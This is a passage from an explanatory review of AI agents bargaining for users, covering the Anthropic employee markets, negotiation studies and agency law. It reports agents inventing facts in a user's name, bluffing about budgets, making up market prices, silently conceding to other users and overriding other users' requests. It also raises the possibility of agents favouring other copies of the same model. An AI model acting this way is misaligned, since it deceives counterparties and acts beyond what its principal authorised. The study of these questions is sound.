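*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models and with a program that calculates its offers. In the game, three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For each of the other colors, each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 per chip. On each of nine turns, one player offers chips of one color for chips of another, and either of the other two players can accept.

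The researchers recruited 216 people, who kept the money they gained from trading. They then replayed the same games with groups of language models, either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values that the other players might have, with a probability for each, and revises it after every acceptance or refusal. It assumes that players accept any trade that leaves them better off, and it makes the offer with the highest

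probability that someone accepts × own gain from the trade.

For example, an agent that values red chips at 80 cents might want to trade green chips for four of them. Before anyone has traded, three of its possible offers compare as follows.

| Green chips offered for four red | Chance that someone accepts | Gain if accepted | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | $1.20 | $0.83 |
| 3 | 52% | $1.70 | $0.88 |
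| 2 | 31% | $2.20 | $0.67 |

Of these, the agent would choose to offer three chips, although it expects a refusal nearly half the time.

The Bayesian agents gained the most in every version of the game, and in the simplest version they achieved 74 per cent of the possible joint gain. They usually asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused. People did about as well as GPT-4o and better than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

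People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. Both language models made offers that others readily accepted but that gained the models little, sometimes giving as many as five chips for one. Some of their offers would have lost them money.

Each kind of player faced only its own kind, so the Bayesian agents might not keep their lead against people. A Bayesian opponent will give four chips for three whenever it gains by doing so, but a person who thinks one for one is fair might refuse.

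*LLM Rationalis?* also compares people with language models, and finds that people adapted to the situation while the models anchored at extremes regardless of how strong their position was. It reports that better models did not negotiate better, which is hard to reconcile with the large gaps between models in *PieArena* and the Yale tournament.

### Counterparties who leave, resent and remember

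People can walk away from a deal that would benefit them, as they did when Facebook's agents kept repeating a demand. Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is cold.

People can also act on resentment. A supplier who feels cheated can deliver late, complain to a manager or warn other suppliers. An AI counterparty in the MIT competition could give a low satisfaction score, but this hurt the other agent only because the organisers counted it. People are also likely to notice an improper request for private information, whereas a language model may follow it as an instruction.

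The MIT agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that memory could make warmth more or less valuable. A person may remember a bad deal for years, and a company can give its agent the transcript of every past negotiation, which would record broken promises more reliably than a person's memory.

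## Anthropic's markets in which agents traded for employees

Two experiments at Anthropic had agents trade things that people owned, whereas the MIT agents bargained over a lamp and a chair that nobody wanted or took home. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in December 2025 where agents bought and sold employees' belongings. In a sequel published in September 2026, *Project Swap*, agents traded books. Because the agents represented real people, the researchers could ask those people what they thought of the results.

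Anthropic tested its own models on employees who volunteered. They probably trusted Claude more than most shoppers would, and they were trading with colleagues they would see again at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the finding that a bigger model gets better deals, although some of the other results are less flattering. As in most of the tournaments, the models were general assistants, so a reward for profit in training can't explain the times they represented someone badly.

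### A market built on short interviews

Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they wanted, and how their agent should behave. Each interview took less than ten minutes, and the employee's answers went into their agent's prompt. Everyone had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

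The agents traded on Slack, a workplace chat service. Software picked agents at random and let each one advertise something, make an offer or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary English, without a fixed procedure. Once trading began, they couldn't consult their users, even to get approval for a purchase. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use agents this way outside an experiment.

The researchers ran the market four times with the same people and interviews. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, meaning the employees would carry out its deals. They learned which run was real only after completing a survey comparing the results of all four.

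In the real market, more than 500 items were on offer, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The average employee took part in five or six deals, as buyer or seller. The goods ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Most participants said they would do it again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for a service like it.

### What the stronger model was worth

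The comparison between models comes from the mixed markets, where nobody actually exchanged goods at the prices below. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. The researchers compared each person's results across the two mixed markets so that someone with unusually desirable things to sell would not distort the estimate.

They treated prices in a similar way, fitting an equation to all 782 deals from the four runs:

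price = item's usual price + adjustment for the run + 2.68 × *S* − 2.45 × *B* + error

Here *S* is 1 if an Opus agent sold the item and 0 if a Haiku agent did, and *B* is the same for the buyer. The estimates depend on the 161 items that sold in at least two runs. According to the equation, an item that two Haiku agents would trade for $20.00 would sell for $22.68 if only the seller had Opus, and for $17.55 if only the buyer did.

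If both had Opus, the price would be $20.23, close to what it was before either upgraded. Each person gains by upgrading, but when everyone does, the gains in price cancel out. The extra deals could still leave people better off, unless Opus agents were mostly taking deals that other agents would have made. The real market, where every agent used Opus, weakly suggests that they were, since it had 186 deals while the other three runs averaged about 199.

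The average price was $20.05, so using the weaker model cost a buyer or seller roughly an eighth of the price. In the simulated purchases that Zhu and colleagues studied, a weaker agent cost buyers about 2 per cent. Anthropic warns that its figures may overstate the effect on a given deal, since Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining harder. If so, a weaker model might do nearly as well when someone else had already matched it with a keen buyer.

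Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same person for $65, a difference ten times the average. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 with Haiku and $65 with Opus, and much of that difference came from the opening prices. Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked the price down, while Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up.

Rowan, who was buying the bicycle, had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In the $65 sale, the agent's advertisement said it had "up to $100" to spend, which the rice buyer would try to hide. The seller's agent asked for about $75, Rowan's agent offered $55, pleading poverty and worn-out boots, and they settled in the middle. The seller could perhaps have held out for more, since the buyer had revealed its budget.

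### Losses that users did not notice

Someone who made five deals with Haiku instead of Opus would have lost about $13 on prices and missed two other deals. The survey responses barely reflected these losses. People rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But an average near 4 can come from deals that all seemed fair or from equal numbers that seemed unfair in opposite directions. On a separate satisfaction question, Opus scored 0.22 points higher out of 7, which could easily be chance.

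The survey also asked people to rank the four runs by everything they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 their result with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage.

The sample is too small to establish that firmly. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus. If 60 per cent of all users really preferred what Opus got them, a test of this size would fail to detect this more than four times in five.

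The 11 may have been right, because they were judging a whole set of purchases and sales. A person who paid $3 too much for a book they love may be better off than one who got a bargain on a book they will never open. A price gap measures how well an agent haggled, which is only one part of representing someone well.

The result is still worrying, because these employees had far more information than a customer would. They could see what happened in all four markets, including what the same bicycle sold for with another agent, while an ordinary seller would see only the $38. Asking the user to approve each deal wouldn't help much with this kind of loss unless the agent also showed what similar things had sold for, since $38 for a broken bicycle looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know that $65 was possible.

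### Instructions to bargain hard

Users could influence the haggling by telling their agents how to do it. One employee, Brian, wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another, Mark, wanted colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". Claude read all the interviews and picked out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. The table compares the effect of that request with that of having the stronger model.

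| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (*p* = 0.057) | +5.2 points (*p* = 0.43) |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 (*p* = 0.030) | +$0.95 (*p* = 0.275) |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 (*p* = 0.015) | +$0.56 (*p* = 0.778) |

None of the effects of aggressive instructions is statistically significant, and buyers who asked for a tough agent may have paid slightly more. The 95-cent figure is adjusted for the prices people had asked for. Before that adjustment, aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also told Claude to ask for about $26 more on average. Naming a high price may therefore have influenced the outcome more than asking for a tough manner, though perhaps these sellers owned more valuable things.

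The evidence that instructions don't matter is weaker than the evidence that models do, because the researchers assigned models at random but people chose their own instructions. The estimates for instructions are also imprecise, and a 5-point increase in the chance of a sale would be useful if it were real. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

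It also seems to conflict with the MIT competition, where results varied with the warmth and dominance of the prompts. But those entrants practiced and rewrote their prompts, while the employees made only a remark or two in a chat. The cowboy example shows that Claude could follow an instruction about style thoroughly, but sounding tough may be easier for a model than working out when to refuse a price of $55.

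### A second snowboard and a new home

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic points out that, in one sense, the agent had understood his taste very well. But it had spent his money on something he was unlikely to need, because an interview about what he would like to buy hadn't revealed what he already had.

A person would probably have caught this at a glance. With five or six deals each over a week, confirming every purchase would have taken the employees very little time. Approval works well for this kind of mistake because the user knows something the agent doesn't, whereas with the bicycle, neither knew what a better negotiator could get.

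Another agent misrepresented the person it was acting for. One employee had offered a free day with her dog, and her agent discussed it at length with a colleague's agent. One of the agents explained a slow reply by writing that "life got busy with moving into my new place" and mentioned a story about a chair. It had made up these details. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human chatting online.

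The invented move was a false statement about a real person, made in that person's name to a colleague who might ask how the new place was. Nothing suggests that the agent made it up to win a better deal, and the day out with the dog went ahead. The cologne buyer's false claim about its budget at least concerned the sale, and its user might have approved of the saving. The user with the invented move got nothing from the false statement, and would learn of it only by reading the conversation or being asked about the chair.

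In both cases the agent filled a gap in its knowledge when it didn't have to. An agent that doesn't know why its user was slow to reply can just apologise for the delay, and one that doesn't know whether its user owns a snowboard can buy something else.

### Five minutes about books

*Project Swap* measured how large such gaps are. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books to one another and haggled on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a summer book they would enjoy.

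Each person also ranked ten books. Comparing this with the agent's ranking directly measures how well the agent knew its user, which the earlier market had no way to do. Ten books make 45 pairs, and Anthropic reports that after a five-minute chat, the agent and the person agreed on which book ranked higher in 61 per cent of pairs. It calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

Tossing a coin would give 50 per cent. In a typical case, then, the agent was right about 27 or 28 pairs out of 45, and a coin would have been right about 22 or 23. Suppose that an agent accepts a swap whenever it thinks that its user would prefer the new book, and that it is right 61 per cent of the time. If a good swap gains as much as a bad one loses, its average gain per swap is

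0.61 × 1 + 0.39 × (−1) = 0.22,

so it collects 22 per cent of what an agent with perfect knowledge of the user would get from the same number of swaps. That is probably too gloomy. An agent should find it easier to tell a favorite book from a hated one than to separate two that its user likes almost equally, and mixing up the second pair does little harm. The 61 per cent figure counts both kinds of mistake the same.

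According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their users. Better models still got better negotiating results when the researchers reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. But skilled negotiating does little for a user who wanted a history book if the agent buys thrillers.

A longer interview might not fix this, because people can't always say what they want. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help users construct their preferences as well as ask about them. For books, it separates "search" features, such as genre, the length of a series and whether there is an audiobook, from "experience" features, such as plots about mistaken identity or a found family. A reader can easily name a favorite genre, but may have enjoyed three novels about found families without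 noticing what they had in common.

The agents in *Beyond expert users* can therefore ask questions, show an item and ask for a reaction, or explain a feature. In a book swap, an agent could spend part of its five minutes showing someone four or five real books from the trading floor. It might learn more about the choice it will face from the person's reactions than from a general talk about reading. The snowboarder could have looked at a photograph of the snowboard and said that he already had one.

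### Three causes of a poor result

When a user ends up with a disappointing book, their agent may not have known what they wanted, may have bargained badly, or may have chosen to give way. The result looks the same in each case. In an invented example, Ana's agent is looking for a book for her, and she would rate each possible outcome out of 10.

| Book | Worth to Ana | What she lost at this step, and why |
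|---|---|---|
| A history of Venice, the best she could have had | 10 | |
| A family saga, the best novel within reach | 7 | 3, because the agent thought she preferred novels |
| A detective story, after another agent got the saga | 6 | 1, because her agent made a weak pitch |
| A travel guide | 4 | 2, because her agent left the detective story for Ben |

Ana loses 6 points in all, half of them because of her agent's ignorance. A better negotiator would recover only the 1 point lost to the weak pitch. The agent's softness accounts for 2 points, but a tougher agent would still have left her with a novel she didn't want.

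Researchers can separate these causes by running the same market again with one thing changed. They could give the agent Ana's own ranking, use a stronger model, or forbid the agent to make sacrifices for other people. In practice, the three losses may not simply add together, because an agent that is sure what its user wants may also bargain harder for it. Models also differ in more than bargaining skill, so Opus may have sold the bicycle for more because it haggled better or because it learned more from the same interview about what its owner would accept.

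Ana can't run the market again, so she would have to ask her agent which books it had tried to get and why it stopped trying. The answer would be useful only if the agent had kept an honest record.

### Giving way so that everyone gets a book

Ana's agent gave up the detective story for Ben's sake. Ben would rate it at 5 and would never read the travel guide. Together they get 9 points if Ana takes the guide and 6 if she takes the detective story. The concession is clearly better for the group, and it serves the organisers' aim of sending everybody home with something to read. But it leaves Ana 2 points worse off, and it isn't obvious that her agent had any right to make that choice for her.

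Arguably, it did. Ana joined a work event whose whole purpose was for everyone to get a book. If she had negotiated in person, she might well have taken the guide, and she might be embarrassed to learn that her agent had left Ben with nothing. If so, an agent that got her as many points as possible would be the one misrepresenting her.

But when Ana gives up a book in person, she knows that she has done it, and Ben can thank her. If her agent does it silently, she just gets a worse book. Her agent also knows very little about Ben. It has only his agent's word that he would hate the travel guide, and his agent has a reason to exaggerate. If Ben would in fact enjoy either book equally, Ana's sacrifice costs her 2 points and gains him nothing. With a probability *q* that the claim is true, the concession changes the pair's total by

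5*q* − 2

on average, so it helps the group only if the claim is more than 40 per cent likely to be true. An agent known to give way will also hear such claims more often. The begging seller in the experiments by Liu and colleagues used the same approach to get a higher price.

In the San Francisco market, some users had authorised their agents to be generous. Mark had said he wanted to help other people explore hobbies and to make trade easier, so an agent that gave a colleague a few dollars off was doing what he asked. Mikaela had told hers to spend under $5 of her money on one gift for itself. It offered $3 for the 19 ping-pong balls, explained why, and got them.

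The seller's agent in that sale replied that it loved the idea of the balls going to "a fellow Claude". There is no evidence that it accepted a lower price for that reason. If it had, the seller would have received less money because of sympathy between two copies of a model, which had nothing to do with what the seller wanted. Such sympathy could become a problem in markets where most agents run on a few companies' models.

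Letting each agent decide how generous to be may not even be good for the group. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave simulated users everyday tasks that involved sharing a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four test environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Appointing a leader and stating the priorities clearly helped when the agents shared a budget.

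This suggests settling the matter before trading starts. The organisers of a book swap could announce that nobody may take a book if it would leave someone else without one, and anyone who joined would be accepting that rule. Otherwise, Claude could briefly ask Ana in the interview whether she would take her second choice so that a colleague could have something to read. Paliskara and colleagues remark that it is unclear how agents that each serve their own user should act for the group. If Ana had given instructions on this point, a duty to follow them would settle her case, but few people chatting about their favorite books would think to mention it.

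## What the law asks of a person who negotiates for another

It was unclear whether Ana's agent had any right to give up a detective story for Ben. Under American law, a human agent's right to do so would depend on whether the agent could reasonably conclude, from what Ana had said or done beforehand, that she wanted to make way for a colleague. The law is fairly settled for human representatives but much less settled for software.

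### Duties to the principal

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) sets out rules that American judges have developed over many cases. Courts often rely on it, though it isn't a statute. An agency relationship begins when one person shows that they want another to act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees.

The agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. A human who buys rice for a café may not take a payment from the rice seller or secretly represent the seller too. She also may not use what she knows about the café's finances for her own purposes or anyone else's.

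The agent must also follow lawful instructions and stay within her actual authority, which covers whatever she reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* suggests that an AI agent arguably exceeded its mandate when it bought an employee a second snowboard. A human agent would have a decent defence, though, because nobody had said that the employee already owned one. If the agent reasonably believed that the employee wanted the snowboard, the purchase was within its authority, even if the employee had no use for it. The better complaint is that a careful agent would have asked whether the employee already had one.

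An agent also has a separate duty of care. LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals*, a textbook chapter, lists it along with duties to keep proper records of the principal's money and to pass on all material facts that affect the principal's interests. A human agent who knew that broken bicycles were selling for $65 would have to tell the principal before selling one for $38, but the duty to pass on facts doesn't help a principal whose agent has never seen the higher price.

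When an agent breaks these duties, the principal can choose among several remedies. Sitkoff (2013), writing about financial advisers, lists compensation for losses or missed gains, recovery of the agent's profit from the breach or the fee the principal paid, and punitive damages. Suppose the café's buyer takes $30 from a supplier for choosing its rice, and the café pays $20 more than it needed to. The owner can claim the $30 instead of the $20. This takes away the buyer's reason to be disloyal, even when the loss is small or hard to prove.

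### Honesty towards the other side

None of these duties protects the counterparty, but a false statement to them can be fraud, whoever makes it. Lawyers must also obey the rules of their profession, which are useful here because ethics committees have tried to work out how far a lawyer may bluff.

Under Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adopt with their own changes, a lawyer may not knowingly "make a false statement of material fact or law to a third ...". Roughly, a fact is material if a reasonable person would give it weight in deciding what to do. Hope Todd, writing for the District of Columbia Bar, observes that the rule "permits a degree of guile". An official comment exempts much haggling because, by convention, people don't usually treat estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material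 fact.

The State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion Interim No. 12-0007* (2014), a draft ethics opinion, works through an invented lawsuit over a car accident. The injured woman would settle for $175,000, but her lawyer says she will never take less than $375,000. The committee calls this allowable "puffery" and adds that revealing her real minimum could break the lawyer's duty of confidentiality. Her lawyer may not invent an eyewitness or overstate her past salary as $75,000 when it was $50,000. The other driver's lawyer may not claim that a $500,000 insurance policy covers only $50,000.

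Under this standard, a lawyer with $26 still to spend could have told the cologne seller "I can go no higher," because the statement was about what the buyer would pay.

The point is less settled than the example suggests. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* stresses the word "ordinarily" in the comment, and notes that the American Bar Association's ethics committee has twice treated a party's actual bottom line as material. The committee also warned lawyers to be careful how they describe a client's position. Perhaps the exact words matter. "My client's written instructions set a limit of $30" is a false claim about a document, and seems much riskier than "We won't pay more than $30", which announces a position.

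Inventing a rival offer is probably forbidden. ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* describes an old car's owner who tells a buyer that someone else has already offered more. The article calls this an expected part of horse trading, but asks whether lawyers may do the same. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* distinguishes a general estimate of value from a specific false claim that someone could verify, such as a misstated cost or evidence that doesn't exist. Whether a rival offer exists is a matter of fact, so inventing one is more like inventing an eyewitness than overstating a minimum price. The same is true of a rice seller making up a wholesale price, and of the trained buyer that made up market prices for second-hand goods. That buyer could have said instead that it thought the goods were worth less.

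False claims about the condition of goods are the easiest to judge, because condition matters to any buyer. A lawyer who knowingly told a buyer that a broken bicycle worked would break Rule 4.1, and any seller who did so would risk a claim for fraud.

According to the comment in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, a lawyer generally doesn't have to volunteer facts to the other side, but a partly true statement or an omission can be misleading enough to count as a false statement. In the Californian example, the injured woman finds a new job at $75,000 a year during a break in the talks and tells her lawyer to hide it. Because the two sides had agreed to exchange information about her lost wages, silence would amount to misrepresentation, and the lawyer may not take part in it.

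On the Edinburgh researchers' honesty scale, an outright lie about a price limit scores as badly as one about rotten fruit, because the score doesn't depend on what a statement is about. A lawyer is ordinarily allowed to lie about a price limit but can be disciplined for lying about facts. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that state bars have punished lawyers for lying about insurance limits. A developer who wanted an agent to be as honest as a lawyer would penalise false claims about goods, costs and rival offers, but could choose not to penalise a false "I can go no higher".

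But software probably shouldn't get the same exemption, because the exemption depends on what the listener expects. The State Bar of California reasons that people negotiating at arm's length should realistically expect the other side to hide its true goals. Lawyers negotiating with each other know this, but a shopper chatting with a store's AI agent may not. In the Edinburgh experiments, the uninformed models were slightly inclined to trust claims they couldn't check.

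The word "knowingly" is also hard to apply when software negotiates. The State Bar of Arizona requires actual knowledge, so carelessness isn't enough. When software writes a lie, its user may never have seen the message, and its developer may not know that the bicycle exists. The cologne buyer's hidden reasoning recorded that it could pay more. This is good evidence that its statement wasn't a mistake, but it doesn't show that any person knew the statement was false.

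### Whose contract it is

American law has long accepted that software can make a contract. *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, part of West Virginia's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, allows electronic agents to form one "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed. The intention that a contract normally requires comes from the people who program and use the machine. If a shop's computer orders stock when supplies run low, the order binds the shop as if an employee had typed it. Despite the name, an "electronic agent" in this sense is a tool with no duties to anyone.

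A harder problem arises when the agent makes a deal the user had forbidden. Suppose the café owner tells a human buyer to pay no more than $2.00 for rice, and the buyer agrees to $2.30. If the owner has given the seller reason to believe the buyer can make such deals, the buyer has apparent authority, and the owner owes the seller $2.30. She can then claim the extra 30 cents from the buyer. She could protect herself by telling the seller her limit, but that would reveal her reservation price.

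If software makes the same mistake, she probably still owes the seller $2.30, since she set it up to buy for her. But she has no human buyer to claim the 30 cents from, so she bears the loss unless she can recover it from the company that supplied the software or a court releases her from the contract because of the mistake.

The uniform act helps people who make mistakes when dealing with someone else's software. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 can cancel the order if the system gave no chance to correct it. The customer must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This rule covers only human errors, so a user whose own agent makes the mistake has to rely on the general law, which gives less protection.

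Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026) explains that under English law, a seller's terms bind an online buyer only if the seller brought them sufficiently to the buyer's attention before the contract was made. An agent may accept the terms without showing them to its user, so a court would have to decide whether showing them to the software was enough.

### What courts have decided so far

Most of the decided cases concern chatbots that gave false information. In 2024, Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for its chatbot's promise of a discount. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* quotes the Canadian tribunal member who heard the case. He said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

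The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, rejected a similar argument in 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A chatbot on a medical company's website had called the company's two doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court found this false and held the doctors, who ran the company, responsible for what the chatbot told consumers, regardless of the data it had learned from. The court allowed its decision to be appealed. DLA Piper thinks courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, which would avoid the question of who knew about the lie. The firm had found no similar American decision by June 2026.

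A court in Hangzhou, China, took a different view when a user called Liang sued over a chatbot's promise to pay him. According to City News Service's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, the court held that AI cannot make "legally recognized expressions of intent", so the promise was not an offer from the company behind the chatbot. The developer had also warned users about errors, which may partly explain why Liang lost and Air Canada's customer won. But taken literally, the court's holding on intent would mean that no AI agent could make an offer for its user, which American law plainly allows.

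American lawmakers and regulators have also resisted the idea that nobody is responsible for what an agent does. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and how much of the blame is theirs. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

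In August 2026, an American appeal court considered a dispute about access to Amazon's website. Perplexity, an AI company, has an assistant that shops there for its users. JOLT Digest recounts that in March a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, because a user's consent did not replace Amazon's permission.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the order on 4 August. The judges held that when someone gives Perplexity's assistant a task, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Perplexity had compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Amazon had replied that Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the site. The judges noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible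 for AI agents.

The ruling is provisional because, as Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) notes, the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and sent the case back. It fits the idea that an agent's acts are its user's acts, but it doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing or lies to a seller.

### Tool or agent

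Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for what its human writers get wrong, so it shouldn't escape liability by replacing them with software.

The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent agrees to act on the other's behalf. A program isn't a legal person, so it can't enter into that relationship or pay damages. On this view, software is a tool, however much discretion it has.

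Whether courts treat the software as a tool or apply the rules on authority makes little difference to a counterparty, because the deployer is responsible either way. It matters more to the user. If the software is simply a tool, everything it does is the user's own act. Under the rules on authority, a user could escape some deals, because apparent authority exists only where the other side reasonably believes the agent is authorised. For example, a seller who hid an instruction in a message to make the agent overpay could hardly claim to believe that the user had authorised the price. The user might also escape that deal under the law of fraud, but would probably have to prove more.

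Agency law would also impose duties of loyalty and care. These do little to protect the person being represented unless someone can pay damages when the agent breaches them, most obviously the company that supplies the agent.

### When the supplier has other interests

An AI agent's supplier can have different interests from its user. It might, for example, earn commission from sellers or use what it learns about people's budgets to sell advertising. It might also supply the agents on both sides, as Anthropic did in its employee markets.

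A human agent who did any of these things without permission would breach their duty to the principal. The American Law Institute allows the principal to consent, but the agent must first disclose every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover either a specific deal or a type of deal that could be expected in the ordinary course of the work. A supplier that discloses only in its terms of service that it "may receive payments from partners" would probably not meet these requirements. It would have a much better chance if it told the principal before the purchase that one seller pays a 5 per cent commission and another pays nothing. A human who acts for both sides must also tell each side and deal fairly with both.

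It is uncertain whether the supplier owes these duties at all. The user chooses the task, and the supplier may never learn that a particular sale took place. If the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about access applied here, the supplier could argue that it provided a tool and acted for nobody. But the supplier decides how the agent bargains and often runs it on its own servers, while the user hands over most of the decisions.

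Financial advisers who trade at their own discretion are in a comparable position, and Sitkoff warns that an adviser who ignores the possibility of owing such duties "acts at his peril". But an adviser has agreed to look after a client's money, whereas a software company can try to use its terms to avoid making any such promise.

Users may instead sue under contract or consumer law. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* reports one such lawsuit. The owner alleges that OpenAI misrepresented what ChatGPT could do and that a contract the chatbot tried to sign should bind OpenAI. If the second claim succeeded, OpenAI would become a party to the deal, which is more than a disloyal human agent would normally face.

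Regulation could set the duties directly. According to Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), Anthropic's researchers point out in *Project Swap* that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients.

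A duty to find the best price would be hard to apply to a used bicycle, which has no quoted price. The test of understanding seems more practical, because *Project Swap* already did something like it by comparing the agents' rankings of books with their users' own rankings. A regulator would have to decide what score is good enough for an agent that spends real money.

### Anthropic's reported talks with law firms

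In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. Anthropic reportedly wanted to know how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. The agents might haggle over goods, settle disputes with customer service or negotiate a salary. The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*未来买东西不用自己砍价？*, 2026) and the Swedish journalist Colliander both summarise the story.

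Anthropic was also weighing how often an agent should check with its user, and how far it should distrust other agents without becoming "paranoid". One idea was for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney.

A signed mandate could settle questions that a ten-minute interview leaves open, such as whether the agent may bluff about its limit or give way to a colleague. It would also record which conflicts of interest the user had accepted. But it wouldn't protect the user against a seller who had never seen it, and it couldn't authorise fraud, since even a human agent is only required to obey lawful instructions.

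Under agency law, a human agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that she should realise the principal would no longer agree to her acting. If the café's buyer learns that the café will close for a month, she should ask before placing the weekly order, even at a good price. The law sets no timetable for checking in, so an AI agent that followed this rule would interrupt its user when something unexpected happened, rather than after a fixed number of messages.

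Lawyers expect each other to bluff about the worst terms their clients would accept. They have more reason to believe each other's factual claims, because a lawyer who lies about a fact can lose the right to practise. An AI agent does not face that penalty, so the other side should check more of what it says.

The law firms may have had less to offer on fairness. Under California's civility guidelines, which aren't binding, lawyers should not take unfair advantage of a superior bargaining position. A strong model might do this to a weak one.

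Users may lose little when their agents negotiate fairly. In *Project Swap*, Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus improved results by six times as much. The users were colleagues swapping books, though, and the gap could be wider when strangers negotiate over a salary.

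## Whether an agent that maximises its own score can act for its user

A human agent owes her principal loyalty because she agreed to act for him. A trained program has agreed to nothing, and its habits are whatever earned points in practice. This suggests an argument against trusting one:

1. Training selected the agent's tactics because they raised a score.
2. The score differs from what the user wants.
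3. The user can't see the tactics or check them.
4. The user therefore has no good reason to trust the agent.

The claim about selection is true of agents trained by reinforcement learning, and roughly true of prompts that people kept because they won tournaments. On its own it is a weak objection, since people also learn to bargain by repeating what worked. Opening at $10 for a $70 bottle of cologne survived training because it scored well, and most buyers would be glad to have an agent do it. But "I can go no higher" may have survived for the same reason. The fact that a tactic tended to score well is not evidence that the user would have allowed it.

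The phrase "its own score" can also mislead, because it suggests that the agent benefits from its score as an estate agent benefits from her commission. The score only guides the agent's training, and usually nobody calculates it after training ends. The user gets an agent with habits that suited its practice negotiations. If those habits serve the user badly, it is probably because the practice didn't resemble the user's situation.

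### What the score leaves out

In most of the experiments, the score is the money the user gains, so the agent is maximising something the user also wants. This is the best reply to the claim that the score differs from what the user wants, and it may be a complete reply for someone buying a bag of rice from a stranger.

Maximising a score works less well when the user has more at stake than the price. Suppose a café's refrigerator fails and the owner's agent has $500 to buy a new compressor, which the supplier would sell for as little as $300. The agent could bluff about its budget and hold out, which gets the part for $340 three times out of four and loses the deal otherwise. Or it could settle sooner at $400, which works 19 times out of 20.

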